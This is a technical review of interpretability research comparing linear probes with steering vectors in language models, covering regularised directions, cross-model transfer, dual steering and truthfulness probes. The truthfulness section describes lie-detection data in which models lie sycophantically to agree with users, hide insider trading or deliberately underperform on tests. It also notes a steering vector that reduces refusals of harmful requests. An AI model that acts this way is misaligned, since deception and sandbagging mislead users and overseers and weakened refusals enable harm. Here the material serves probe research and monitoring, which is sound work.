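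For the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹Δμ, the pattern is the mean difference Δμ, up to scale. Σ_h is the sum of the within-group covariance, Σ, and a between-group term that lies entirely along Δμ. Multiplying Σ⁻¹Δμ by Σ gives Δμ, and multiplying it by the between-group term gives a multiple of Δμ. The discriminant and the mean difference are therefore the filter and the pattern of the same concept.

### An example with correlated noise

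Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the concept raises the first by 1 and the second by 0.5, so Δμ = (1, 0.5). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.9, so they rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the concept. Inverting the covariance matrix gives

Σ⁻¹Δμ ∝ (1 − 0.9 × 0.5, 0.5 − 0.9 × 1) = (0.55, −0.40).

The discriminant is about 63° from Δμ. If the groups are normally distributed, d′ is 1.36 for the discriminant and 0.85 for Δμ, so their AUROCs are 0.83 and 0.73. The discriminant does better because subtracting part of the second number cancels much of the shared noise. Even the first number alone, with an AUROC of 0.76, is a better probe than Δμ.

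Steering along Δμ until the first number has risen by 1 moves the average activation without the concept exactly to the average activation with it. Steering from the same starting point along the discriminant until the first number has risen by 1 lowers the second number by 0.73, although the concept raises it. The gap between the two numbers is then 1.23 larger than in the average activation with the concept. That difference is 2.7 times the gap's standard deviation within a group, so few real inputs produce such an activation.

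The concept in this example is linear in a strong sense, because it adds the same displacement to every activation. So if steering along a probe's weights fails, that isn't evidence that the concept is nonlinear or that the model doesn't use it. The researcher should also try steering along the probe's pattern.

The covariance also affects probe transfer. Suppose the concept adds the same displacement in a second context, but the two numbers are uncorrelated there. The best probe in that context is Δμ, with an AUROC of 0.79, while the discriminant from the first context scores only 0.64. By the usual comparison with the ceiling, the probe has failed to transfer, even though the concept has the same pattern in both contexts. Comparing the mean differences would show that the pattern is the same.

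Mean differences also have a weakness, since they include everything that differs on average between the two groups. A pattern shows how activations change with a probe's score, but only an intervention can show which part of that change affects the model's behavior.

### What makes a push effective

Which vector steers better depends on how the later layers use the activation, which the example doesn't specify. Suppose the log-odds of a concept-related answer are r·h plus a constant, for some vector r. Adding v to h then changes the log-odds by r·v. The table gives this change in the example when v has length 1, for four possible vectors r, also of length 1.

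| What the later layers read (r) | Push along Δμ | Push along the discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| The mean difference, (0.89, 0.45) | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| The first number, (1, 0) | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| The second number, (0, 1) | 0.45 | −0.59 |
| The discriminant, (0.81, −0.59) | 0.46 | 1.00 |

If the later layers compute the concept using the same weights as the discriminant, adding the discriminant increases the result more than adding any other vector of the same length. The distinction between filter and pattern therefore doesn't prove that the mean difference steers better than the discriminant.

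Length may also be the wrong measure of a push's size. If we measure size by vᵀCv for some matrix C, the push with the greatest effect at a fixed size is v ∝ C⁻¹r. When C is the identity matrix, this measure is the squared length and the best push is r. Setting C = Σ⁻¹ instead penalizes pushes in directions where activations vary little. The best push is then Σr, which is the mean difference Δμ if r is the discriminant. So a researcher who wants to stay close to natural activations should steer along Δμ even when the later layers read the concept with the best possible filter.

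### Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions

Sadeghi and Becker put these choices to an experimental test in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Earlier studies had compared a trained probe with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker instead compared a whole family of directions that runs between the two:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how much the covariance affects the direction. A very large λ gives the mean difference, and as λ shrinks, the direction approaches the discriminant. The following shows how the direction changes with λ in the two-number example.

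| λ | Direction, with the first number scaled to 1 | Angle from Δμ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.73) | 63° | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | (1, −0.54) | 55° | 0.82 |
| 1 | (1, 0.06) | 23° | 0.75 |
| 10 | (1, 0.44) | 3° | 0.73 |
| Infinite | (1, 0.50) | 0° | 0.73 |

In a real model, λ can't be zero. Sadeghi and Becker estimated the covariance from 2,944 answers or 1,000 reviews, fewer than the thousands of entries in h, so the matrix has no inverse. With a very small λ, the formula picks out the part of Δμ that lies outside all the variation within the training groups. That part separates the training examples perfectly, but it may not separate new ones well. Their experiment therefore covers only regularised versions of the discriminant. They express λ in units of τ, the average variance within the groups per entry of h.

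The researchers studied truthfulness and sentiment in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, the probes classified TruthfulQA answers as true or false. The researchers measured steering by how much it changed the difference in log-likelihood between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probes classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative from their first 120 words. To measure steering, the researchers gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and recorded the log-odds of eight positive words over eight negative ones.

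A direction could seem to steer well only because it disturbs the model more. To prevent this, Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same level of side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering. The permitted side effect was small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Matching the side effect on neutral sentences doesn't guarantee that two directions disturb the answers to the actual questions equally.

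In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe lay close to the discriminant end, at λ between τ and 3τ, and its AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98. The mean difference scored only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best much closer to the mean difference, between 10τ and 316τ. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, using a coarser set of directions. The best steering directions lay further towards the mean difference than the best probes in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in 55 of them the two ranges didn't overlap. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer. Neighbouring layers of one model are similar, so the 60 results aren't independent. The best steering direction stayed at 3τ or beyond when Sadeghi and Becker allowed a quarter or four times the side effect.

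The clearest example of a direction that works for steering but probes badly is the mean difference in Gemma. Its AUROC was 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, which is barely useful for detection, yet steering along it worked. The researchers would have missed this if they had discarded directions that probe badly.

### How much worse the best probe steers

The size of the disadvantage depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ, which is near the best probe, had 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's steering effect when side effects were equal. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference (0.99 to 1.11 times its effect), and a direction between the two ends steered better than either. When Sadeghi and Becker chose that direction on one part of the data and tested it on another, its effect was 27 to 56 per cent larger than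 the mean difference's.

Most of the sentiment gain came from a mismatch in the texts. The mean difference came from the ends of long review excerpts, but steering was done after a short excerpt and the phrase about the overall experience. As a control, Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, they removed an instruction that had appeared only during steering and changed the separator between question and answer. The table gives effects relative to the mean difference, and "matched" refers to the control.

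| Concept and model | λ = τ, original | λ = τ, matched | Chosen direction, original | Chosen direction, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 | 1.07 | 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 0.99 |

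With matched texts, the sentiment gain disappears in LLaMA and Gemma and shrinks in Qwen, and directions near the best probe steer much worse than before. A mean difference is the right pattern only for the kind of text and position it comes from, so the original setup put the mean difference at a disadvantage.

In the matched result for truthfulness in Gemma, the direction at λ = τ beats the mean difference by 30 per cent because removing the instruction weakened the mean difference more than the probe direction. The effect of the mean difference fell from 0.56 to 0.19, while the effect at λ = τ fell from about 0.36 to 0.25 (calculated from the ratios in the table). This doesn't seem to be a counterexample, since the best steering directions still lay further towards the mean difference than the best probes.

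In LLaMA and Qwen, the later layers do not seem to read truth with the best probe's weights. If they did, pushing along the probe would have the largest effect for a given length. It had at most a quarter of the mean difference's effect, even though the limit on side effects allowed a longer push. Sadeghi and Becker instead tested the assumption that only the part of a push along Δμ affects the answer. Using only the angles and the measured side effects, they correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases. They also predicted most of the shape of the curves (correlations of 0.91 to 1.00), although any rule that favours directions near Δμ would do fairly well on this measure. Their predictions underestimated the gains for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, so the part of the push perpendicular to Δμ must also have had an effect in those cases.

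For a third concept, the two directions had more similar effects. Sadeghi and Becker trained probes to recognise factual questions that the model failed to answer correctly in any of six attempts, then steered towards this "unknown" state to make the model decline to answer. On wrong answers that the model rarely repeated, the mean difference raised the refusal rate by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, while the probe direction raised it by 32, 28 and 18. The two directions consistently tend to differ for truthfulness and sentiment, but steering with the probe direction can lose anywhere from almost none to most of the effect.

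### Carrying directions between models

Transfer between models also shows that a probe and a steering vector are different objects. Two models have different activation spaces, so a direction from model A has no defined meaning in model B until we know how the spaces correspond. Researchers often assume that a linear map M plus a constant takes A's activations to B's, and they estimate it by running both models on the same texts.

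A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels, and a push δ in A becomes Mδ in B. A probe needs a map N in the reverse direction, from B to A. If Nh_B approximates A's activation, then

w·(Nh_B) = (Nᵀw)·h_B

so the probe's weights in B are Nᵀw. The two rules differ for the same reason that a change of units affects a push and a probe's weights in opposite ways.

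Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that such maps exist between models trained on similar data with the same tokenizer. They mapped steering vectors from Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B. They report that one mapped vector, which reduces refusals of harmful requests, had the same effect as a vector computed directly in the larger model. The effects of mapped and direct vectors were also highly correlated on most multiple-choice tests of behaviour. However, their formula as written adds the map's constant to every steering vector, whatever the concept, so the constant may account for part of the effect. They also note that other researchers had found mixed or negative results for such maps.

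Sadeghi and Becker applied the two rules across their three model families, fitting the maps on neutral sentences. Two concepts and six ordered pairs of models gave twelve comparisons. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect of the target model's own mean difference, and this share was smaller than the probe's in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

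This doesn't establish that the directions for reading a concept are more alike across models than the directions for changing it. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds of 0.8 for strong sharing and 0.5 for weak sharing. By these thresholds, one comparison showed sharing of the probe only, two showed sharing of both the probe and the steering direction, and nine were inconclusive. The two percentages are also hard to compare, because AUROC can't exceed 1. A probe near that limit can lose a third of its separation d′ and still keep about 85 per cent of its above-chance AUROC. Measured by d′, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of their separation, which was still more than steering kept in nine of the twelve comparisons, including all six for truthfulness.

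The maps may cause some of the loss in steering. They explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variation in the target model's activations on neutral text, but only 13 to 47 per cent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. All twelve comparisons also use the same three models, so an oddity in one model would affect eight comparisons.

There is much stronger evidence that probes and steering vectors need different conversion rules. When Sadeghi and Becker moved Gemma's mean differences into LLaMA and Qwen with the rule for steering vectors, steering had 62 to 81 per cent of the effect of those models' own vectors. When they used the rule for probes instead, it had between −13 and 7 per cent of that effect. Probes transferred into Gemma with the steering rule kept at most 17 per cent of the above-chance AUROC. A researcher who used one rule for both could therefore conclude that two models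 share no direction for a concept when the only error was in the conversion.

### Dual steering

If a probe is the wrong kind of object to add to an activation, it should be possible to convert it into the right kind. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model's last layer, where each token y has a stored vector γ(y) and a probability proportional to exp(h·γ(y)), with h the activation. The method builds on an earlier finding by Park, Choe and Veitch that, at this layer, the vector used to read a concept differs from the vector used to change it.

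Every activation h determines a set of token probabilities, and so an average token vector, φ(h), weighted by those probabilities. Probe weights combine with an activation in the same way as token vectors do, through the product w·h. Park and colleagues therefore add the probe to φ(h) instead of h. In *dual steering*, the researcher looks for a new activation h′ for which

φ(h′) = φ(h) + t·w

where t is the steering strength.

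Suppose the model is completing "He is my" with one of three tokens, whose vectors are (−1, 1) for "father", (1, 1) for "mother" and (0, 0) for "friend". The log-odds of "mother" over "father" are twice the first entry of h, so a probe for gender points along (1, 0). We want to make "mother" as likely as "father" without changing the probability of "friend".

| State | Activation | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
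|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (−2.18, −0.81) | 79% | 1% | 20% |
| Probe added to the activation | (0, −0.81) | 23.5% | 23.5% | 53% |
| Dual steering | (0, 0.69) | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Adding the probe to the activation makes "friend" the most likely token, even though the probe does not measure that word, because steering lowers the probability of "father" before it raises that of "mother" enough to compensate. The first entry of φ is the probability of "mother" minus that of "father", and the second is their sum. Dual steering changes the first entry of φ and keeps the second at 0.80, so "friend" stays at 20 per cent. This requires changing the activation's second entry as well.

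In the same example, the context "She is my" would exchange the probabilities of "father" and "mother", and the activation would be (2.18, −0.81). Ordinary steering that adds the whole difference between the two contexts' activations gives the right probabilities for all three words, with "friend" back at 20 per cent. The probability of "friend" changes only at intermediate strengths, so a response curve measured at half strength would suggest a side effect that is absent at full strength.

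The theorem behind dual steering concerns all the activations that give the probe a chosen score c. Park and colleagues prove that if one of them changes the token probabilities least, as measured by the KL divergence from the original probabilities, it must satisfy the equation for dual steering. As a function of h′, that divergence is

log Σ exp(h′·γ(y)) − φ(h)·h′ + constant

where the sum runs over all tokens. Its gradient is φ(h′) − φ(h). At the lowest point on the plane w·h′ = c, the gradient can't have any component within the plane, because moving that way would reduce the divergence further. So φ(h′) − φ(h) must be perpendicular to the plane, which makes it a multiple of w.

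A second part of the theorem guarantees that dual steering disturbs unrelated concepts as little as possible, under two assumptions. The probe must give the exact probability of the concept for every activation, so that this probability is the same everywhere on the plane. The token probabilities must also factorise, meaning that the balance between male and female is the same for "father" and "mother" as for every other pair, and the probabilities of words outside the pairs don't depend on the concept. The total divergence then splits into a part due to the concept, which is fixed on the plane, and a part due to everything else, so minimising the total minimises the second part.

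In practice, the researcher reaches h′ in small steps. Each step Δh solves

Cov(γ)·Δh = ε·w

where ε is a small number and Cov(γ) is the covariance of the token vectors under the model's current probabilities. This is another case of the rule C⁻¹r, with the cost of a push now measured by the change in the model's predictions. When the model puts nearly all its probability on a few tokens, the covariance matrix is almost singular and the equation may have no solution. Park and colleagues add a small multiple of the identity matrix, much as λ does in Sadeghi and Becker's family. At first this tends to spread the probability over more tokens, until the concept can vary among them.

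Park and colleagues tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B, by changing verb forms and switching from English to French, and on MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions to images. Both dual and ordinary steering could raise the concept's probability almost to 1. As the concept's probability rose, dual steering kept more of the total probability on the paired words, changed the rest of the distribution less, and better preserved the ranking of unrelated words. In one example, the model had to continue a sentence about what it costs taxpayers "to build and". Ordinary steering towards third-person verbs moved much of the probability to the unrelated word "to", while dual steering moved it from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". In an image search steered from cats to dogs, ordinary steering temporarily ranked a picture of both a cat and a dog first.

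Dual steering is designed to minimise a quantity close to these measures, so its advantage is unsurprising. The experiments are more useful as a check that the advantage survives when the assumptions fail. The assumptions did fail to some extent, because steered activations usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural activations with the same probe score. For several concepts, ordinary steering with the mean difference between activations also kept the probability on the paired words, although it could still change the ranking of unrelated words. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that adding a vector works best when the vector is close to the mean difference.

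Dual steering does not directly give a method for the middle layers, where most steering is done. The formula for Cov(γ) relies on the token probabilities being a known function of h, and at a middle layer that function includes all the remaining layers. Park and colleagues leave this case to future work. Researchers can compute a probe's pattern at any layer from only a sample of activations, and can then steer along both the pattern and the probe's weights.

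## Directions that can be read across domains but do not steer

A probe trained on many domains at once can find a single direction that works in all of them, but steering along that direction may not help, even though it seems to capture what the domains share. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this for truth in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Steering along the shared direction made a model slightly worse at preferring correct answers to incorrect ones, while steering along most domain-specific directions made it slightly better. They propose that a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from some that work in every domain to some that work in only one.

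### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

The study covers five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. For each of the first four, a language model wrote about 600 true statements and 600 false ones. It made the false ones by adding "not", changing a number or substituting wrong information. The ethical set has 4,000 short descriptions of actions from an existing dataset, each followed by a verdict on whether the action is wrong.

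Two further sets contain lies. For *sycophantic lying*, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions and took its answers as its beliefs. They then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who favoured a particular answer. They counted a reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. They paired each lie with a reply to the same question and biography, but with the user favouring the answer the model already believed. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish the lies from the honest replies by detecting agreement.

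In the *expectation-inverted* set, the user tells the model to "pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The user expects false statements, so the researchers label the true ones as lies. They also use three existing benchmarks in which a model hides insider trading, deliberately underperforms on a test, or lies while playing a role.

The probes are logistic regressions on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations at layer 33, averaged over the response tokens. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and probe type by how well the probes transferred among the five kinds of truth, so the scores on those transfers are somewhat optimistic.

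| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one domain | New examples from that domain | above 0.95 |
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lying | about 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | about 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | close to the best single-domain probe |

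The labels explain part of the failure on the expectation-inverted set. The researchers label the true statements there as lies, so a probe that tracked only literal truth would score 0, while one that tracked only whether a statement meets the prompt's demand would score 1. We would expect a score near 0.55 from a probe that tracks a mixture of the two, like the earlier probes that von Klinski and colleagues found to be tracking compliance.

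The joint probe does well on this set, so it can't be a probe for literal truth. After the dishonest-person prompt, it has to score a false statement the way it scores a true one elsewhere. von Klinski's team labelled answers by fact regardless of the prompt, so their best probe would classify that false statement differently.

### What joint training proves

Ying and colleagues take the joint probe's success as evidence that general truth directions exist even where probes fail to transfer between domains. They are right in that one direction separates the examples in every domain, but that direction may only be a sum of unrelated ones, as Gurnee and Tegmark suspected of their latitude probe.

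Suppose each of ten domains has its own direction, perpendicular to the other nine, and the noise is equally large along all ten. A probe for one domain scores exactly at chance on the others. In each domain, a probe along the sum of the ten directions picks up the signal from one direction and the noise from all ten, so its separation d′ is smaller than the single-domain probe's by a factor of √10. If the single-domain probes have a d′ of 10, the sum has a d′ of 3.2 and an AUROC of 0.99 in every domain.

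The five kinds of truth aren't arranged like this, since their probes transfer to one another, but the example could describe how sycophantic lying relates to the rest. The results in the table don't rule this out, because the joint probe was trained on examples from every domain it was tested on. To rule it out, the researchers would have to leave sycophancy out of the joint training and then test on it, as Cho and colleagues did with their question-answering datasets.

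### Why ordinary angles mislead

Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weights. Ying and colleagues instead weight the comparison by Σ, the covariance matrix of the target data:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

They call this the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity*. It is the covariance between the scores a·h and b·h divided by the product of their standard deviations, so it equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data.

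Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 1 and 0.0001. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8 and seem almost opposite. But the second number hardly varies, so the two probes give nearly identical scores, and their cosine weighted by variance is 0.998. Real activations have many such low-variance directions. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192, so noise in the remaining dimensions can hide a real agreement between two probes.

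Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine between the source probe and a probe trained on the target predicted transfer AUROC almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), much better than the ordinary cosine did (R² = 0.56). A follow-up, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), repeated the comparison with three models, several layers and two other kinds of task, such as telling whether a man or a woman wrote a text. R² ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for the weighted cosine and from 0.06 to 0.72 for the ordinary one.

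The follow-up also gives a mathematical proof of why the relationship between AUROC and the weighted cosine is nearly linear. If the target has equal numbers of positive and negative examples and the scores in each group are normally distributed, a source probe with separation d′ has an AUROC of Φ(d′/√2). If the target's own probe separates the groups almost perfectly, its score is practically the label, so the weighted cosine is the correlation between the source probe's score and the label, which is d′/√(4 + d′²). Both quantities level off at similar rates as d′ grows.

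| d′ of the source probe | AUROC | Weighted cosine | 0.5 + 0.564 × weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The slope is 1/√π ≈ 0.564 and doesn't depend on the task. The fit gets worse if Σ leaves out the variation between the two groups (R² = 0.83). It also gets worse if the target's probe is a mean difference (R² = 0.79), because a mean difference is not the best direction for reading.

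Much of the fit behind the R² of 0.98 may mean only that a source probe separates one half of the target dataset about as well as the other half. The target probe's score is close to the label by construction on its training data, which always had fewer examples than the activation has entries. The researchers computed d′ on the same data, which inflates it. The follow-up reports a d′ between 22 and 2,725 for the target's own probe, whereas an AUROC of 0.95 on new examples corresponds to a d′ of only 2.3.

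The weighted cosine doesn't save any labelling either, because it needs a probe trained on labelled target data, and a researcher with those labels could measure the transfer AUROC directly. It is more useful for judging claims that two directions are unrelated. Cho's team and Poulis and colleagues both reported nearly perpendicular truth directions. If they measured this with ordinary cosines, their results are weak evidence that the probes read different things.

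### Rotated directions that still transfer

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) shows that a direction can rotate far without spoiling a probe. Tsatsos studied harmful requests instead of truth, and moved probes between models instead of between domains. For each of four base models, he trained a probe to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones and applied it unchanged to two models derived from that base. One was *distilled*, meaning its developers had fine-tuned the base on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The other was the chat model made by the base model's own developer. Because both descend from the base model and keep its architecture, he could apply the probe without the linear map that a transfer between unrelated models needs.

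The prompts came from XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that share alarming words, such as "kill" in killing a computer process and killing a person. Tsatsos measured the angle between the mean differences in the two models. If rotation by an angle θ were the only change, and the two groups were round clouds of equal size, the old probe would keep a fraction cos θ of the separation that a new probe achieves in the derived model.

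| Base model | Rotation | Share predicted | Share kept | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.82 | 0.98 | −0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.82 | 0.88 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 31.2° | 0.86 | 0.92 | +0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30.5° | 0.86 | 0.95 | +0.010 |

In the distilled Llama model, a new probe has an AUROC of 0.930. A rotation of 35° would keep 82 per cent of its separation, which should lower the AUROC by only about 0.04, to 0.886. The old probe scored 0.897. It may have lost less than predicted because part of the rotation was perpendicular to its weights and so did not affect the score. The evidence for this is weak, since the share of separation kept is uncertain by 0.11 to 0.19 in each model and the chat models showed no consistent pattern.

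Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Distillation rotated most of them about as far as the safety direction, and it rotated the direction for prompt length further in every model. A rotation of 30° is therefore not evidence that distillation changed how the model represents harm in particular.

It is less clear what the probes detect than how well they transfer. On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, the base models' probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a text-only classifier. They flagged 29 to 42 per cent of benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes still transferred on these prompts, with changes in AUROC between −0.015 and +0.053, but part of what transferred was sensitivity to how harmful a prompt sounds. Tsatsos ran no steering test, so it is unknown whether the same vectors would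 still steer after rotation.

### Sycophancy before and after post-training

Ying and colleagues also compared base models with chat models, but they trained new probes in each and measured transfer between domains. They trained the probes on every kind of truth except ethical and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but fell to 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. They conclude that the further training that turns a base model into a chat model (post-training) moves the model's representation of sycophantic lying away from that of other falsehoods, and suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

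The drop also appeared in a smaller Llama model, but it appeared in two Qwen models only when the researchers regularised the probes more strongly. Fine-tuning also rotates many directions, so the directions for two domains could diverge for reasons that aren't specific to sycophancy. A comparison with pairs of unrelated concepts, like Tsatsos's controls, would show whether the drop is specific to sycophancy. Testing the explanation of behaviour would also require an intervention, such as moving the sycophancy direction back and checking whether the model gives in to users less often.

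### Extracting general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues used a two-stage procedure built on *iterative nullspace projection* to find directions at both ends of the range. This method trains a probe, removes its direction v from every activation by replacing h with h − (h·v)v, and trains a new probe on what remains. Repeating these steps gives a series of perpendicular directions.

1. Train on all domains together and collect the directions. These are the general ones.
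2. Remove them from the activations, then run the method again on each domain separately. These are the domain-specific directions.

Between the two stages, they also removed directions shared by some groups of domains. The number removed is 14 in the main text but 21 in one appendix figure.

The first general direction was 85 per cent accurate on logical statements and 100 per cent on insider trading, with the other domains in between. Later general directions also worked across domains. Most domain-specific directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others, so each domain has some signal of its own.

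The procedure can find several perpendicular directions even if the model stores only one version of truth. In the earlier example with correlated noise, the concept has only one displacement. If we remove the best probe's direction, (0.55, −0.40), the groups still differ along the perpendicular one, (0.40, 0.55), with an AUROC of 0.70, so the procedure would report two directions.

A second experiment avoids this problem with LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to read one chosen domain. After the researchers erased one of the five kinds of truth, new probes for the other kinds still worked in their own domains. They transferred to some domains but failed completely on others, depending on which kind had been erased. This is better evidence for directions shared by some domains but not all.

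### The steering test

Ying and colleagues ran the steering test on Llama-3.1-8B rather than the 70B model used for the main transfer results, although the smaller model's probes transferred in a similar pattern. They extracted one general direction and 14 specific ones from the five kinds of truth, the sycophancy set and several older sets of factual statements. They did not include the expectation-inverted set, so this general direction differs from the joint probe's in both training data and model.

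The test used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified. For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with an answer of the same type taken from another question, such as one person's name with another's. They measured how much steering changed

log P(correct answer) − log P(incorrect answer),

so a positive change means the model favours the correct answer more strongly. To steer, they added α·d to the output of the MLP at layer 15, at every token, with α = −2. The average change was +0.05 for the specific directions and −0.07 for the general one.

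The paper never states which way d points. It probably points towards lying, since the paper calls lies the positive examples when it describes the sycophancy data. Because α is negative, all the pushes would then be towards truth, and the general one would have the opposite of its intended effect. If d pointed towards truth instead, the specific directions would have improved the answers by pushing the model towards falsehood. A run with α = +2 would have been a simple check, because a linear effect changes sign with the push.

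The average change for the general direction, −0.07, is also not the same as no effect. If the model ignored that direction, the average would be near zero, but it was slightly larger in size than the +0.05 for the specific directions and had the opposite sign. Both changes are tiny. Starting from even odds, +0.05 raises the correct answer's share of the two probabilities from 50 to 51.2 per cent, and −0.07 lowers it to 48.3 per cent. The paper reports no results for random vectors of the same length, so we can't tell how much of these changes any vector of that length would cause.

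The effects were smallest on questions where the model initially favoured the incorrect answer. They were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, on the 10% of questions where it was most confident of the correct answer. A linear effect would not depend on the model's initial preference, so a general change in confidence fits these results better. For example, if steering multiplied every difference in log-probability by 1.02, a difference of 5 would increase by 0.10 and a difference of 0 would not change.

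The changes in each answer's probability also fit this account. The effective specific directions mainly lowered the probability of the incorrect answer, while the general direction raised the probability of both answers, and raised the incorrect one more. The researchers took the incorrect answers from unrelated questions, which made them easy to reject, so making these implausible names even less likely is not the same as resisting a plausible misconception.

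### Why the general direction might fail

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that the model uses only the specific ones. This would explain why the general direction can be read in every domain, but not why steering along it backfires. Suppose it is the sum of 14 perpendicular unit directions, rescaled to length one, and that steering along these directions changes the log-odds by +0.05 on average. If the effects add, steering along the general direction should change the log-odds by 14 × 0.05/√14 = +0.19, more than a typical specific direction does. The explanation therefore requires either a nonlinear response or very unequal weights in the sum. The general direction also cannot be a sum of the specific directions in the experiment, because the procedure made them perpendicular to it.

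The paper suggests that the choice of questions could also explain the result. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge, and many of the specific directions came from factual statements. The general direction also had to detect sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy hurt the answers even more than the general one did. If the joint probe gives sycophancy a large enough weight, a linear model can produce a negative total effect. If this explanation is right, the general direction should do better on questions where a user pushes for a wrong answer, which the experiment didn't test.

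Steering may have failed because both kinds of vector are probe weights, which steered truthfulness poorly in most of Sadeghi and Becker's tests. Joint training may make this worse, because the probe has to cancel whatever varies within each domain. Steering along the general probe's pattern instead of its weights would show whether the vector was poorly chosen or the model doesn't use the direction.

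Until someone runs these controls, the paper's recommendation to use general directions for monitoring and specific ones for steering is only partly supported. A large table of transfer scores supports using general directions for monitoring, but the evidence for steering with specific ones is a single small effect, measured at one strength in one model.

### Reading whether reasoning is on track

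In the truth experiments, a better steering vector might still exist. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, checked for this by training a vector directly for its effect. They trained a four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters to play an arithmetic game in which it combines six numbers to reach a target, writing out its moves one by one. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, for example, it can reach 425 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. If a move makes the target unreachable, the model has to write a special word, BACK, to return to an earlier state. Its final answer was right on 71 per cent of test problems.

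The researchers trained probes to detect whether the target was still reachable and to predict whether the final answer would be right. The AUROC for the final answer was well above chance early in the solution and rose to about 0.94 by the end. Part of the early signal may be the problem's difficulty, which steering can't change.

They then steered with probe weights, mean differences, and vectors found by gradient descent. To find the last kind, they froze the model and searched for the vector that most increased the probability of a correct final expression. Only for contrast, the paper also describes a vector made by subtracting the model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterward, which the researchers didn't test. That vector is in weight space, so there is no particular layer or token at which to add it.

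None of the three vectors reliably helped. Out of 256 problems, steering the attention heads with the mean difference corrected at most 5 wrong answers and spoiled 4 correct ones. The optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3, while the probe weights, applied to all 22 heads, corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering at more points in the solution mostly spoiled more answers. The optimised vector's counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 percentage point to a gain of about 3. The researchers may also have missed the best steering strength, because they compared strengths on only 16 validation problems per setting.

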